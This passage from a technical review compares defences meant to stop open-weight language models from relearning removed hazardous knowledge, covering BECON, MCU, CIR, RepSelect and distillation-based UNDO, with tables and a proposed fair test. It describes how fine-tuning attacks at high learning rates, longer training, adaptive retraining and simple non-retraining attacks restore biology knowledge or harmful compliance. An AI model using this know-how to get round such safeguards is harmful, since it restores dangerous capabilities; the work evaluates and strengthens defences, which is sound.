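For unlearning, Nguyen and colleagues compared NPO with and without the BECON defence on Zephyr-7B. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, the model's accuracy on WMDP biology was 36% with BECON and 63% without it (the paper reports 1 minus accuracy, so 0.64 and 0.37). The 63% is about what Zephyr-7B scored before any unlearning in McKinney and colleagues' tests.

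That is a clear benefit, but an attack with 60 samples is very small. Nguyen and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks on Llama 2 7B, this time to test whether harmful training would make the model answer malicious prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. RepNoise is the noise-based method that Proud and Fram tried on Perl.

| Attacker's learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
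|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 times higher | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 times higher | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| 20 times higher | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 200 times higher | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

At the highest rate, the choice of defence makes almost no difference. Longer training has a similar effect, raising BECON's figure from 1.0% after 5 passes through the data to 52.5% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

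Unlike SpecDef, BECON leaves the model able to learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, the protected model classified news articles better than the unprotected one (88.5% against 84.1%) but did slightly worse at school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%). It also lost about 4 points on two tests of common sense and elementary science.

### Editing what retraining does not restore

Two methods from 2026 are meant to choose a better place for the unlearning edit. A model's activations vary along many directions, but a few of these, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation. According to *RepSelect*, the dominant components in biology text correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", and even to words like "the", while the minor components correspond to more specialised content.

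Most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant components, and so does an attacker's fine-tuning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive an approximate formula for how much of the edit along one component an attack reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose c · σ² · T equals 3 for a dominant component, so that the attack reverses 95% of the edit. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 3%. By this formula an attacker who trains for 100 times as long would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because the training signals along minor components differ from example to example and tend to cancel out.

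Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the top few components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

Here h is the list of activations, each vₖ is one of the directions to remove, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ is the amount of h along vₖ. The loss then acts mainly on what is left of h. The test of MCU used Llama 3.1 8B, retraining it on 80% of the facts and asking it about the other 20%. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of from the loss.

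| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology before relearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – | – |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% |
| With MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 81% |
| With CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

The combination is impressive, especially as it barely affects general knowledge. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU alone helps very little. MCU is also somewhat delicate. When Xiao and colleagues left the average activation in place, the biology score after relearning rose to 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

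*RepSelect*, from the developers of CIR, also works on the weight updates. It finds up to 512 dominant directions in the update that unlearning would make and shrinks each in proportion to its strength, so a direction 50 times as strong as the weakest of them keeps a fiftieth of its size. In one analysis, the top 50 directions received 34% of an attacker's weight changes, 33–41% of those made by older unlearning methods, and about 6% of those made by RepSelect.

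The test limited every method to the same small disruption of the model's performance on ordinary text, then retrained the models for ten passes on separate hazardous examples. After retraining, RepSelect still reduced the probability of the forbidden answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method, across three models and five datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, retraining raised the probability of the correct biology answers only from 1.7% to 3.3%.

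The multiple of 4 to 40 overstates RepSelect's advantage. On Llama's biology questions, NPO and RMU had barely reduced the probabilities when they reached the limit on disruption, so part of RepSelect's advantage there is that it can unlearn at all under such a strict limit. The attack was also fairly small, with 282 training examples for biology, far less text than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

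*RepSelect* tests its defence against an attacker who knows the method and concentrates retraining on the directions it edited. This attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The result is encouraging, though the defence's own developers designed the attack.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about as good a target as unlearning could have. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the old abilities back, so training a model to give the same answers as another evidently doesn't give it the same weights.

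Their solution is to train a new network instead of keeping the old weights. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student learns what appears in the teacher's outputs but mostly doesn't acquire the knowledge the teacher suppresses. The same step should in principle make a lock trained by RL harder to undo, because a student trained only on refusals about Stephen King has little information from which to learn the facts. This is an inference, and it would be weaker if the teacher's answers leaked any of those facts.

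Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, damaging the weights without erasing them, and then repairs the copy by distillation. More noise makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires a longer repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

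For a large model, 60% of the cost of retraining is still enormous, and a developer who could afford it might prefer to filter the data and retrain from scratch. The method makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil its model into a smaller one, since it could first make the original model unlearn the hazardous material.

### Why defences fail against new attacks

Independent testers have generally found these defences weaker than their developers did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review from August, estimates that the defences withstand "only around several hundred steps" of fine-tuning in independent tests. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples, and 500 steps of 8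 examples each come to 4,000. The evidence behind the estimate also predates MCU, RepSelect and BECON. That evidence includes a 2024 evaluation by Qi and colleagues, which the review cites for two problems: results that depend heavily on the attacker's settings, and large losses of knowledge and fluency in models that do resist retraining.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested simple attacks that required no retraining on models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Tamirisa and colleagues had said that TAR was not meant to stop such attacks, but a real attacker could still use them.

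The defences fail in this way because each one blocks only particular routes to knowledge that is still in the weights. TAR's objective covers only the attacks it simulates. BECON flattens the surface within a short distance of the released weights, so a large enough step lands outside the flat area. SpecDef assumes that the attacker will train the network in its released form. RepSelect and MCU depend on the attacker's text varying along much the same directions as the forget set. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, which should help, but they think there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can remove.

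Distillation into a fresh network is different because it is meant to leave no hazardous knowledge to recover. An attacker can still teach the model the subject again. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any guarantee that recovery will be slow must also limit how the attack can proceed.

### A fair test

The mistakes in these studies suggest a procedure for comparing defences:

1. Bring all the defended models to about the same accuracy on the forbidden questions, then compare the damage to their other abilities. In the sweep of ten defences, starting scores ranged from 20% to 41%. *RepSelect* does the reverse and matches the damage, which also works if the tester reports the accuracy. Every method should get the same amount of tuning.
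2. Retrain on some of the facts and test on others, as Deeb and Roger did.
3. Attack each model at several learning rates, for several lengths of time and with several kinds of text, including mixtures. Run the same attacks on the original model and on a model whose lock is known to be weak.
4. Test the model repeatedly during each attack and report the attacker's best result. If 25 attacks leave a model at 28% and one restores it to 70%, the average is a reassuring 29.6%.
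5. Test general ability again after the attack, in case retraining broke the model. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a success for SpecDef, which is reasonable because it is of no use to the attacker, but a tester needs to know whether that is why the biology score stayed low.
6. Give the defended model, with a full description of the defence, to people who had no part in developing it, and let them try attacks without retraining as well.

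The results should also include the least time and money a successful attack needs, since thousands of training steps can still take little of either. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training text would hold an attacker back.
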